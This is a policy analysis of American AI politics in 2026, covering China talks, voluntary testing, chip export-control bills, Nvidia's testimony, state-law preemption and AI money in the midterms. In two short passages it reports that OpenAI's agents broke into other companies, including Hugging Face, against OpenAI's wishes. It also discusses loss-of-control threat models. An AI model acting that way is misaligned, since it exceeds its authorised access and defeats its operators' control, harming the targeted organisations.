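Trump's visit to China in May 2026 revived the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who organized the summit for the American side, wanted to stabilize relations while advancing American interests. Edgard Kagan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, expected the two sides to discuss a framework for future talks about AI risk. Experts told MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, that this would not necessarily reduce competition between the two countries.

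Semafor reported that Bessent wanted the two "AI superpowers" to work out best practices so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". This goal was more limited than a pause, which would restrain the superpowers themselves. American politicians disagreed even about this, and not along party lines. Some valued a channel to Beijing but didn't trust China, and others thought that talking could backfire.

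The September summit produced roughly what Bessent had wanted. On September 25, the American side announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. It said both countries had agreed to use Trump's new name for the technology. In a statement the next day, China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", although it said it valued Washington's use of the other term, according to Reuters. The next exchange was due by November.

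An incident channel could help prevent retaliation if an American lab's agents broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's broke into other companies in July. Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government, and the channel would let Washington explain quickly. But the channel is for use after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't require any lab to slow down. The senators got direct talks with China about AI but no mutual pause.

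Supporters of a pause can still see the dialogue as progress, because the two governments could use it to settle Triolo's questions about testing. Opponents can accept it because neither country has to stop anything while the talks go on.

Senators argued mostly about other aspects of the summit. Daines praised the two presidents for working constructively and said the United States had to keep leading in AI. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, accused Trump of "giving away the store to China" in exchange for limited promises on farm goods and minerals. Some Democrats want Trump to bargain with Xi over AI, but their party attacks him for bargaining with Xi over trade. A president who made concessions for an AI pause could expect the same attack from both parties.

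### What the administration did instead

At home, the administration relied mainly on voluntary testing. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued on June 2, the government asks AI companies to submit advanced models for testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Companies can decline to take part, whereas a mandatory license would let the government refuse permission.

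The order also required officials to write a framework for the tests. Fortune (2026) reported that they met the deadline in early August but did not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits. Officials need the companies' technical knowledge, but outsiders cannot judge how much the companies softened the framework because it is unpublished.

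The administration has been much tougher when it saw a threat to national security. The Commerce Department's June order cutting foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models resembled a small freeze on deployment, and it required no new law. OpenAI also limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with officials. These restrictions are hard to reconcile with Trump's later promise to "only encourage" AI. Some of his officials also talk about AI differently than he does. Bessent wanted guardrails against misuse, and Vance has spoken of "spiritual dark energy" around AI. These differences concern when the government should intervene, and Bessent does not support a halt.

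Five Democratic senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, complained to the administration on August 3 that sudden restrictions made American models look unreliable and gave customers a reason to switch to Chinese ones. In the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), they asked what standards the government used to decide that a model was risky enough to justify restricting its development or release. They wanted Congress to put the process into law. So Democrats also make a version of the China argument when they dislike a restriction, although these five objected to unpredictability, and a clear law could be stricter than the current arrangement.

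Some Republicans have also asked whether voluntary measures are enough. In a May letter (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, suggested that the administration consider how the government could gain the insight to assess models for loss of control and for the ability to automate AI research. He also suggested that it consider when companies should be "expected or mandated" to report national-security information. Amodei had described loss of control and automated AI research as dangers in September, and Banks raised them as part of the competition with China. A mandatory reporting law might therefore win Republican votes that a pause would not.

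Trump preferred another voluntary arrangement. On September 29 he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The auditor resembles the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised, and the accord extends the idea to companies that had not promised any. All of the terms concern how a company supervises itself, so a company could comply with them without slowing its training.

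The accord also helped Trump politically. He could tell worried voters that the companies had accepted oversight, and tell investors and hawks that he had not slowed anyone down. He had promised to name someone to oversee it, and on October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell their shareholders, so he knows how auditors work and how companies get around them. But the accord contains only promises, so it gives him no laws to enforce as he had at the commission.

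## National-security hawks and the fight over chips for China

Nvidia signed the White House accord alongside the AI labs, but by December 2026 many members of both parties no longer trusted the company to supervise itself. Nvidia designs the leading chips for training frontier models, and hawks have spent two years trying to keep the best of them out of China. They are now close to succeeding, but they are much less united on whether the United States should slow down its own AI.

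### Two theories of how to win

Most hawks want to deny China advanced AI chips. Each step up in a model's ability takes far more computing power than the last, so a lab that is short of chips must train smaller models or wait longer. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called advanced chips the "keystone in this archway" at a June event, according to the Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *U.S. In ‘Indefinite’ AI Race With China, Congressmen Say* (2026). He assumes that any chip sold to a Chinese company can also serve the Chinese military. Senator Jim Banks, speaking beside him, wanted to "never send" American AI chips to China. Republican John Moolenaar and Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi have backed a House bill to track exported chips, and Chuck Schumer has pressed Trump to restrict China's access.

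Nvidia's theory is that selling chips to China keeps the country dependent on them. Developers who train on Nvidia chips write their software for them, and switching to another maker takes time and money. As long as Chinese developers buy American chips, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers and less money to improve their own. Washington could also threaten to cut off the supply one day. Jensen Huang told reporters in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (2025). He supported export controls in principle but said Nvidia could not sell weakened chips to the Chinese because "they won't accept that".

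Parts of the administration agree with Nvidia. Sriram Krishnan measures success by market share, and Trump has let Nvidia sell some fairly advanced chips. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman, made a similar case to conservative readers in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*. He wanted the world to keep using American chips and warned that new restrictions would harm the industry.

Chan (2026), the Brookings researcher who doubts that "race" is the right word, gave the House China committee evidence for both theories in April. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but Chinese makers had 41% by 2025. Huawei was expected to produce 750,000 of its latest chips this year, with a design that makes it easier for Nvidia's customers to switch to them. Chan thought American controls had spurred this effort and might speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long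 run. But he also found that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term, because labs struggled to get enough computing power. Chinese factories still have trouble making advanced chips in quantity because they cannot buy the Dutch company ASML's best machines.

The choice between the theories therefore depends partly on timing. If superintelligence could arrive within a few years, delaying China now may be worth a stronger Huawei later. If the contest lasts for decades, the case for selling chips is stronger. Mast and Banks describe the race as "indefinite", which fits awkwardly with a policy whose clearest benefits come early.

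However, the dependence theory has a problem regardless of timing, because China already intends to replace American chips with its own. In 2014, well before the controls on AI chips, it drew up plans to lead in every major part of chipmaking by 2030. Its latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome those controls. In the meantime, China can use American chips to stay competitive until its own are ready. Huang's remark about weakened chips also suggests that China isn't dependent, since a dependent customer would take whatever it could get.

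### From the H200 decision to the defense bill

In the second half of 2025 the administration moved towards allowing chip sales to China. In August it agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell chips there in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Trump has repeatedly said China should not have.

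Congress could have responded that month by passing the GAIN AI Act, which Banks had proposed. It would have given American companies the right to buy advanced chips before Nvidia could export them to China. Banks wanted it included in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the measure with White House support, and negotiators removed it, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

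The H200 decision led to many licenses but, at first, no deliveries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes government records that Mast released in November. By May 11 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Nvidia and AMD had delivered none of these chips by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, Eastland reports.

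Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused Nvidia in December of selling "nearly a million advanced chips to China". If she meant the chips in these records, she was counting approved sales as completed ones. The records are still awkward for the administration because they show how many chips it was willing to let China buy.

The administration tightened its own rules in November 2026. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. A week later, it restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and major Nvidia customer, and six other Southeast Asian companies.

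Congress is now considering three stronger measures:

| Bill | What it would do | Sponsors include |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Block sales of chips at Blackwell level or above to China and other countries of concern, and stop Chinese AI companies from using such chips remotely | Banks, Warren, Mast |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Representatives Bill Huizenga (Republican) and Bill Foster (Democrat) |
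| MATCH Act | Have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment, then extend US controls to foreign firms such as ASML and Tokyo Electron | Senator Pete Ricketts (Republican) |

The MATCH Act is the hawks' best reply to the objection that controls push China to make its own chips, because it targets the machines China would need to make them. Negotiators softened the act slightly by replacing a ban on foreign companies servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that they get American permission.

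Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, agreed on December 3 to put all three bills in the final defense package. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, according to Eastland. Neither chamber has passed the package yet. The administration had helped write parts of the bills but had not endorsed them by mid-November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

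Accounts of the AI OVERWATCH Act differ on how long its ban would last. Eastland says at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe an updated version with a permanent ban. Eastland also describes the ban as starting with Blackwell-level chips, so a future Commerce Department might still be able to license the H200.

### What Huang told Congress

Huang answered questions from House leaders in private on December 1 and from the Senate Banking Committee in public two days later. Many of the questions were about Megaspeed, which the Justice Department is investigating over possible smuggling. The New York Times had reported in October that US intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive, who had a close relationship with Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang told senators he did not believe she was a spy. Beijing has called the espionage allegations unfounded,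 and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Huang's testimony about smuggling was the most useful part for chip policy. He conceded that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China illegally but denied that his company had knowingly diverted any. He blamed a long supply chain, saying the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling", as NPR reported in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

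Both statements help the case for the Chip Security Act. If Nvidia cannot follow its chips after several resales, inspecting its direct customers will not be enough, and the government needs a way to locate the chips themselves. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own software for locating chips. That requirement weakens the group's objection, though smugglers may find software easier to defeat than a device built into the chip.

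The hearings did not establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof, and a person familiar with the Justice Department's investigations told NPR that prosecutors do not view Nvidia as a target. Mast still thought afterward that Nvidia had the controls of a video-game chipmaker, and Moolenaar said it had "endangered America's lead in the AI race". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department approved the H200 licenses, is due to testify in private on December 17.

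Banks also used the Senate hearing to revisit his 2025 defeat. After Huang said the best chips should go to American companies first, Banks asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill to guarantee that. Huang said he did not know the bill's details.

### What the hawks say about a pause

Scott opened the same hearing with the argument about China, saying "Sitting this race out is not an option," according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who also supports adding chip restrictions to the defense bill, opposes a halt too. After Amodei's September essay, he said that losing to China would be "a threat to every single American", according to Gulf News' *Trump administration reluctant to slow AI, Democrats see urgent need*. Two days later he ruled out a moratorium and said AI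 companies could regulate themselves.

Hawks like these support both chip controls and fast American development as ways to widen the US lead over China. Mast said that denying China chips would let the United States "advance ourselves more ahead". He did not present it as a way to let the United States slow down.

Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, made a more careful case against slowing down. He admitted that rogue AI was a risk but saw a far bigger risk that "a malevolent actor" would have better AI than the systems protecting Americans. This is a serious argument, since a country might need advanced AI to find and fix the weaknesses that an attacker's AI would exploit. But it assumes that the protective AI does what its owners want, and OpenAI's agents did not do what OpenAI wanted when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

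David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, was open to companies slowing themselves down. He has said that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. But in September he told the labs that if their unreleased models were frightening enough, "I support your decision to be responsible," the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) reported. Sacks could support this without accepting a national slowdown, because one lab's voluntary decision would leave its American competitors free to continue.

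Mark Beall's argument that slowing China also protects the US lead gives hawks the clearest reason to accept some delay at home. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar but weaker claim in May 2026. He said the United States and China could set up a protocol on AI safety only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Bessent opposes a halt, but he treats the lead as making caution possible.

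Democrats are more willing to support both tight chip controls and a slowdown. Warren and Ro Khanna do, though neither is a typical hawk. Warren co-sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act and signed the September letter asking Trump to consider a mutual pause. At the hearing she called for Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". Khanna, now the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wants a full pause on self-improving AI and said that Amodei's proposal "doesn't go nearly far enough".

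### Loss of control as a threat to the nation

Some hawks see an uncontrolled AI as a threat to national security, just as a hostile army would be. The fullest statement of this view is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is the former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who is now at Meta, ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

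They reason that if one country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it might use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either fear would give a rival reason to sabotage the project, first by spying and cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centers. If every government knows this, none should attempt a sudden dash for superintelligence. The three call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

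The result could look much like a mutual freeze on the most dangerous projects, enforced by threats instead of a treaty. Yet the paper rejects a moratorium, because armed forces want some of the abilities that would trigger one, such as hacking, and neither side could be sure the other had stopped. It recommends that the United States keep competing in military and economic uses of AI and in chip manufacturing, and that governments track the location of every advanced chip, as they do with the material for nuclear weapons. The Chip Security Act would do part of this tracking.

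Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work, because governments could not tell when to carry it out. A lab might get close to superintelligence by improving its methods inside an existing data center. A rival could therefore act too late, or attack a harmless project and start a war. The paper responds that governments could get information from inside labs by hacking them or recruiting their staff. They could also announce beforehand what would provoke them, and accept inspections to prevent mistakes.

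That answer is only partly convincing. METR relied on Anthropic's internal data to study the company's speedup in 2026. A spy might get such data, but a government that expected sabotage would hide its best project and let fewer people near it. The strategy is most stable if both countries are easy to spy on, but neither much wants to be.

Members of Congress who worry about losing control of AI have asked for less drastic measures than a freeze. Banks, who has raised the idea of mandatory reporting by AI companies, wrote in May of a "dual mandate" to beat China while dealing with security dangers. Nathaniel Moran, who told the 2025 hearing that America had to win, now helps lead a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats in September on a bill about catastrophic risks, including biological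 weapons. These efforts would give the government more warning without requiring any lab to stop training.

### An alliance about chips

Many safety advocates support the hawks' chip bills because controls weaken the strongest objection to slowing down, that China would take the lead. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes research and advice on AI risk, estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that Chinese labs could not keep up without American help, including chips. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could probably slow down and keep its lead, partly because China is short of chips. If so, Congress could regulate American labs without waiting for Beijing to agree.

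Chip tracking could also help advocates of a treaty. Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are before they could check what anyone was doing with them, and the Chip Security Act would start such records for exported chips.

The hawks can support the same bills without believing that AI might kill everyone. At the Huang hearing, Warren said that whatever people thought of AI regulation, she had not met a single American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI technology against the United States. The costs fall mainly on chip companies and equipment makers. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, but it is based in the Netherlands, whose voters don't elect members of Congress.

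A freeze would put the costs on American labs and their investors, and hawks would have to give up progress they consider essential to national defense. To support one, they would need to believe that American AI was more dangerous than China's, or that the country could halt without losing its lead. Better chip controls might persuade some of them that the lead would survive a halt. But Scott and Johnson support the controls and still reject a halt, so a longer lead does not automatically make people willing to use it for safety.

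The alliance also makes a mutual freeze harder to negotiate. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes Chinese experts who say both sides of the American debate want to contain China. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, but the two sides do largely agree about chips. Beijing could reasonably suspect that any pause would come with permanent limits on its computing power.

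The chip bills would also affect what Washington could offer Beijing in return for a pause. If the AI OVERWATCH Act bans sales for 18 months, a president could offer advanced chips from about mid-2028. If the ban is permanent, Congress would first have to approve any such offer.

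## Investors, campaign money and the 2026 midterms

Technology investors asked Congress to stop states from restricting AI, while hawks were asking it to slow China's AI with chip controls. The investors lost a Senate vote in July 2025, got an executive order that December, and then spent heavily on the 2026 elections. They said state rules would help China win, although those rules were much weaker than a freeze.

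### The moratorium that failed 99–1

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium on state AI laws in 2024. Senator Ted Cruz took up the idea in May 2025, and Republicans put it into President Trump's tax and spending bill. The first version would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that lawmakers later changed it so that only states that held off on regulating AI would get certain federal subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure.

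Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Sam Altman both supported the moratorium, according to *US Senate removes controversial ‘AI moratorium’ from budget bill* (Bellan, 2025). The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Altman told Cruz he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of rules. Other supporters talked about China, including Ryan Fournier, who chairs Students for Trump and works for an AI start-up. He wrote that the moratorium would stop California and New York "from handing our future to Communist China", according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

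Many Republicans opposed the moratorium anyway. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led a majority of the party's governors in a letter against it. Some senators wanted to keep their own states' AI laws and feared losing broadband grants, according to Axios (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn wanted to protect a Tennessee law that restricts the use of AI to copy musicians' voices. Steve Bannon and the activist Mike Davis distrusted the companies, and Davis called the measure an "AI amnesty" for monopolists. Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also opposed the moratorium, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

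Cruz nearly saved the measure. On the Sunday before the vote, Blackburn agreed to a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and artists' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* reports that she partly hoped Cruz would then advance her bill on children's online safety. But that night a legal research group, LawAI, published an analysis suggesting the exemptions might not work. States could still have lost the power to enforce an exempt law if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Bannon and Davis phoned Blackburn's office, and on Monday night she joined Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision.

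The Senate passed the amendment to remove the moratorium 99–1 after four in the morning on July 1, 2025. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no, and even Cruz voted to remove his own proposal. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because once the deal collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little reason to go on record defending a measure that was going to fail. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, said it had looked as though it might survive just hours earlier.

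The 99 senators who voted to strike the moratorium on state AI laws were not voting to slow AI. Cantwell said the result would allow Congress to write a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that all conservatives wanted to beat China but had "different prescriptions for doing so". The China argument failed here because many people who agreed that the US was in a race with China did not believe that Tennessee's law would cause it to lose.

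### Preemption by other means

Trump tried again in November 2025, telling Congress to put a single federal standard in the annual defense bill or pass it separately. He wrote that without one "China will easily catch us in the AI race." Republicans left the standard out of the defense bill, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the text published in the Federal Register, begins with a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and concludes that American companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation". Because a president cannot repeal state laws, the order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with listed laws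 would lose access to some federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress, but told them it should not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers or how states buy and use AI themselves.

In the legislative framework it published on March 20, 2026, the White House said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but that Congress should let local authorities decide where data centers go, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reported that House Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption of state AI laws to a package of popular bills on children's online safety.

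The pressure had some effect even without a new law. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill died in the Utah Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

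As of December 2026, no federal statute broadly preempts state AI laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years. Their narrower July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. But in November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Under floor preemption, a federal law overrides only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, Lau and colleagues report.

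Investors would gain little from a federal floor, because a company working nationwide would still have to meet the strictest state's requirements. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, gave a fair example of the problem at a panel on December 1. Some online safety laws make companies verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information they could use to do it, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia, on the same panel, objected to any long halt to state lawmaking because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

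### What Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz want

David Sacks is a venture capitalist who served as White House AI czar from January 2025 to March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers. In a December 2025 post that MRC Free Speech America (2025) quotes, he argued that AI is interstate commerce. A company may develop a model in one state, train it in another and deliver it over national networks, so he thought the Constitution gave the federal government the job of regulating it. He added that "a confusing patchwork of regulation" would not win the race.

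The next month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he worried about what would happen "if we have 1,200 different AI laws in the states", Fortune (2026) reported. Schruers's trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Complying with 131 laws could still burden start-ups, but they are not the companies racing China at the frontier, and bills on catastrophic risk tend to exempt them. The heaviest duties in Fiefia's bill, for example, applied only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million a year.

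Sacks has also cited competition with China to oppose federal rules. In May 2026 he, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led a last-minute push against an executive order on voluntary testing, according to Fortune (2026). Trump put off signing it, saying the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. The draft would have let companies submit models up to 90 days before release, but the version he signed in June reduced that to up to 30 days. Sacks later warned against "an FDA for AI", the kind of licensing agency Max Tegmark wants, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

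In July he pointed to Kimi K3, a strong new Chinese model, and wrote that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet", according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Axios took this as a reply to Anthropic, which had just proposed that the government be able to block models that failed independent safety tests. Kimi K3 is evidence that China is close behind, so a delay could put the American lead at risk. But American companies did not need government approval to release their models when Kimi K3 appeared, so its success doesn't show that approval rules help China.

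David Sacks backed a voluntary slowdown in September, telling Anthropic and OpenAI that "you are the ones setting" the pace, according to ANI's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He thought they had a commercial reason to slow down anyway, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their products could bring enormous lawsuits. He objected to their asking for regulation first, which he compared to blackmail. The next day he told CBS News that China would "race ahead" if the US paused all development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

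These two statements are hard to reconcile. If Anthropic and OpenAI set the pace, the United States would lose about as much of its lead if both slowed down voluntarily as it would if a law required them to. Sacks could reply that companies can speed up again whenever they like, while an agency might keep its powers permanently. That is a reasonable concern about regulators, but it has little to do with China.

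Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, has lobbied for a single set of federal rules. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the firm, OpenAI and Google spent months warning that state laws could overwhelm a young industry and harm American competitiveness with China. The December order followed these warnings. The firm's political allies say they want light federal regulation that would replace state rules.

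Other people in business want stricter federal rules. According to Lau and colleagues, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, published a plan in November for mandatory incident reports, legal liability and government power to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. The plan would allow something close to a freeze on releasing a dangerous model, though not on training it. Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?* reported that Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the 2008 housing crash, suspected the AI companies of wanting to hold back competitors and create publicity before selling shares. So investors can oppose a slowdown without mentioning China.

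### Two networks of AI money

Andreessen Horowitz and its allies started a super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The founders copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had used a super PAC to reward friendly candidates of both parties and punish unfriendly ones. Leading the Future has two affiliates, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its nonprofit arm can run issue ads without naming its donors.

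The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its main committee reported $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*), so a large part of the $125 million must have been outside that committee. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Andreessen and his co-founder, Ben Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

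Brockman's political donations are awkward for OpenAI. Altman agreed in September that the industry needed to pace itself, while Brockman was a leading donor to a group that opposed candidates who wanted to regulate the industry. Brockman gave the money personally, so the donations are not proof of what the company wants.

Leading the Future put the China argument in positive terms. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported that when the group announced a $2 million advertising campaign for Republican Senate candidates in September, its co-strategist Zac Moffatt spoke of an "enormous opportunity to continue leading the world in AI". He had earlier said the group supported candidates who understood the need for a national framework. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* made the link to China more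 explicit, reporting critics' claim that guardrails on the industry could cede growth to China.

Public First, co-founded by Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the largest group on the other side. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, the group's political arm had raised $80 million, about half of it from Anthropic. The company was therefore paying to elect people who would regulate both it and its competitors. Critics who suspect Anthropic of regulatory capture can point to that donation, though it also funded support for rules that many safety advocates with no stake in the company want.

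Public First said it had spent more than $63 million by the end of the campaign, and Leading the Future had spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Both AI networks spent far less than Musk, who alone spent more than $445 million on the elections.

### Alex Bores and the Manhattan primary

Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, who ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. As a member of the New York State Assembly, he had designed the state's AI regulation law, and the network's donors wanted Congress to override state rules of that kind.

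Think Big spent over $8 million against him, nearly 30% of what Leading the Future spent on all its primaries. Public First spent $15 million to support him. He lost and blamed AI "oligarchs". Politico's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) accepted much of that account, saying Big Tech's money had "buried" him.

But Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him. Perhaps attacks change more votes than praise does, or perhaps voters cared about other things and neither side's money mattered much. We can't tell which from one Democratic primary in Manhattan. We also can't tell whether voters were worried about China, since people can have reasons unrelated to AI for rejecting a candidate who wrote an AI law.

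The network's donors may still have wanted the race to frighten other legislators. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, said the message to Congress was "Be afraid", and thought Leading the Future was trying to keep members from taking political risks on AI safety. If so, the effort partly backfired. The attack on Bores brought more safety advocates into the campaign. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again.

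### Who won, and what the money had to do with it

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November. Leading the Future, the industry's network, backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still uncalled. Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. On these figures, the industry's network looks more successful, with a win rate of 85% to Public First's 59%.

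However, Leading the Future spent much of its money on candidates who were likely to win anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 48 had a 95% chance of winning without help and the other eight had an even chance. We would expect

40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42

of them to win if the group had spent nothing. So a record of 41 wins is compatible with money that changed no result. Public First's lower success rate could likewise mean that it took on harder races.

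Leading the Future's riskier bets went badly. In South Carolina, American Mission and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on Republican Senator Darline Graham, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, both Republicans, lost after American Mission had spent more than $500,000 on each. But the country was moving towards the Democrats, and several Republicans backed by Public First also lost. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing these candidates with similar ones who received none.

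Both networks had mostly stopped spending before the general election. The Intercept's analysis of Federal Election Commission records, relayed by HR NEWS, found that they put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Money can have more effect in a primary, where voters know less about the candidates and cannot simply choose their party. By autumn the industry had also become unpopular enough for its open support to hurt a candidate.

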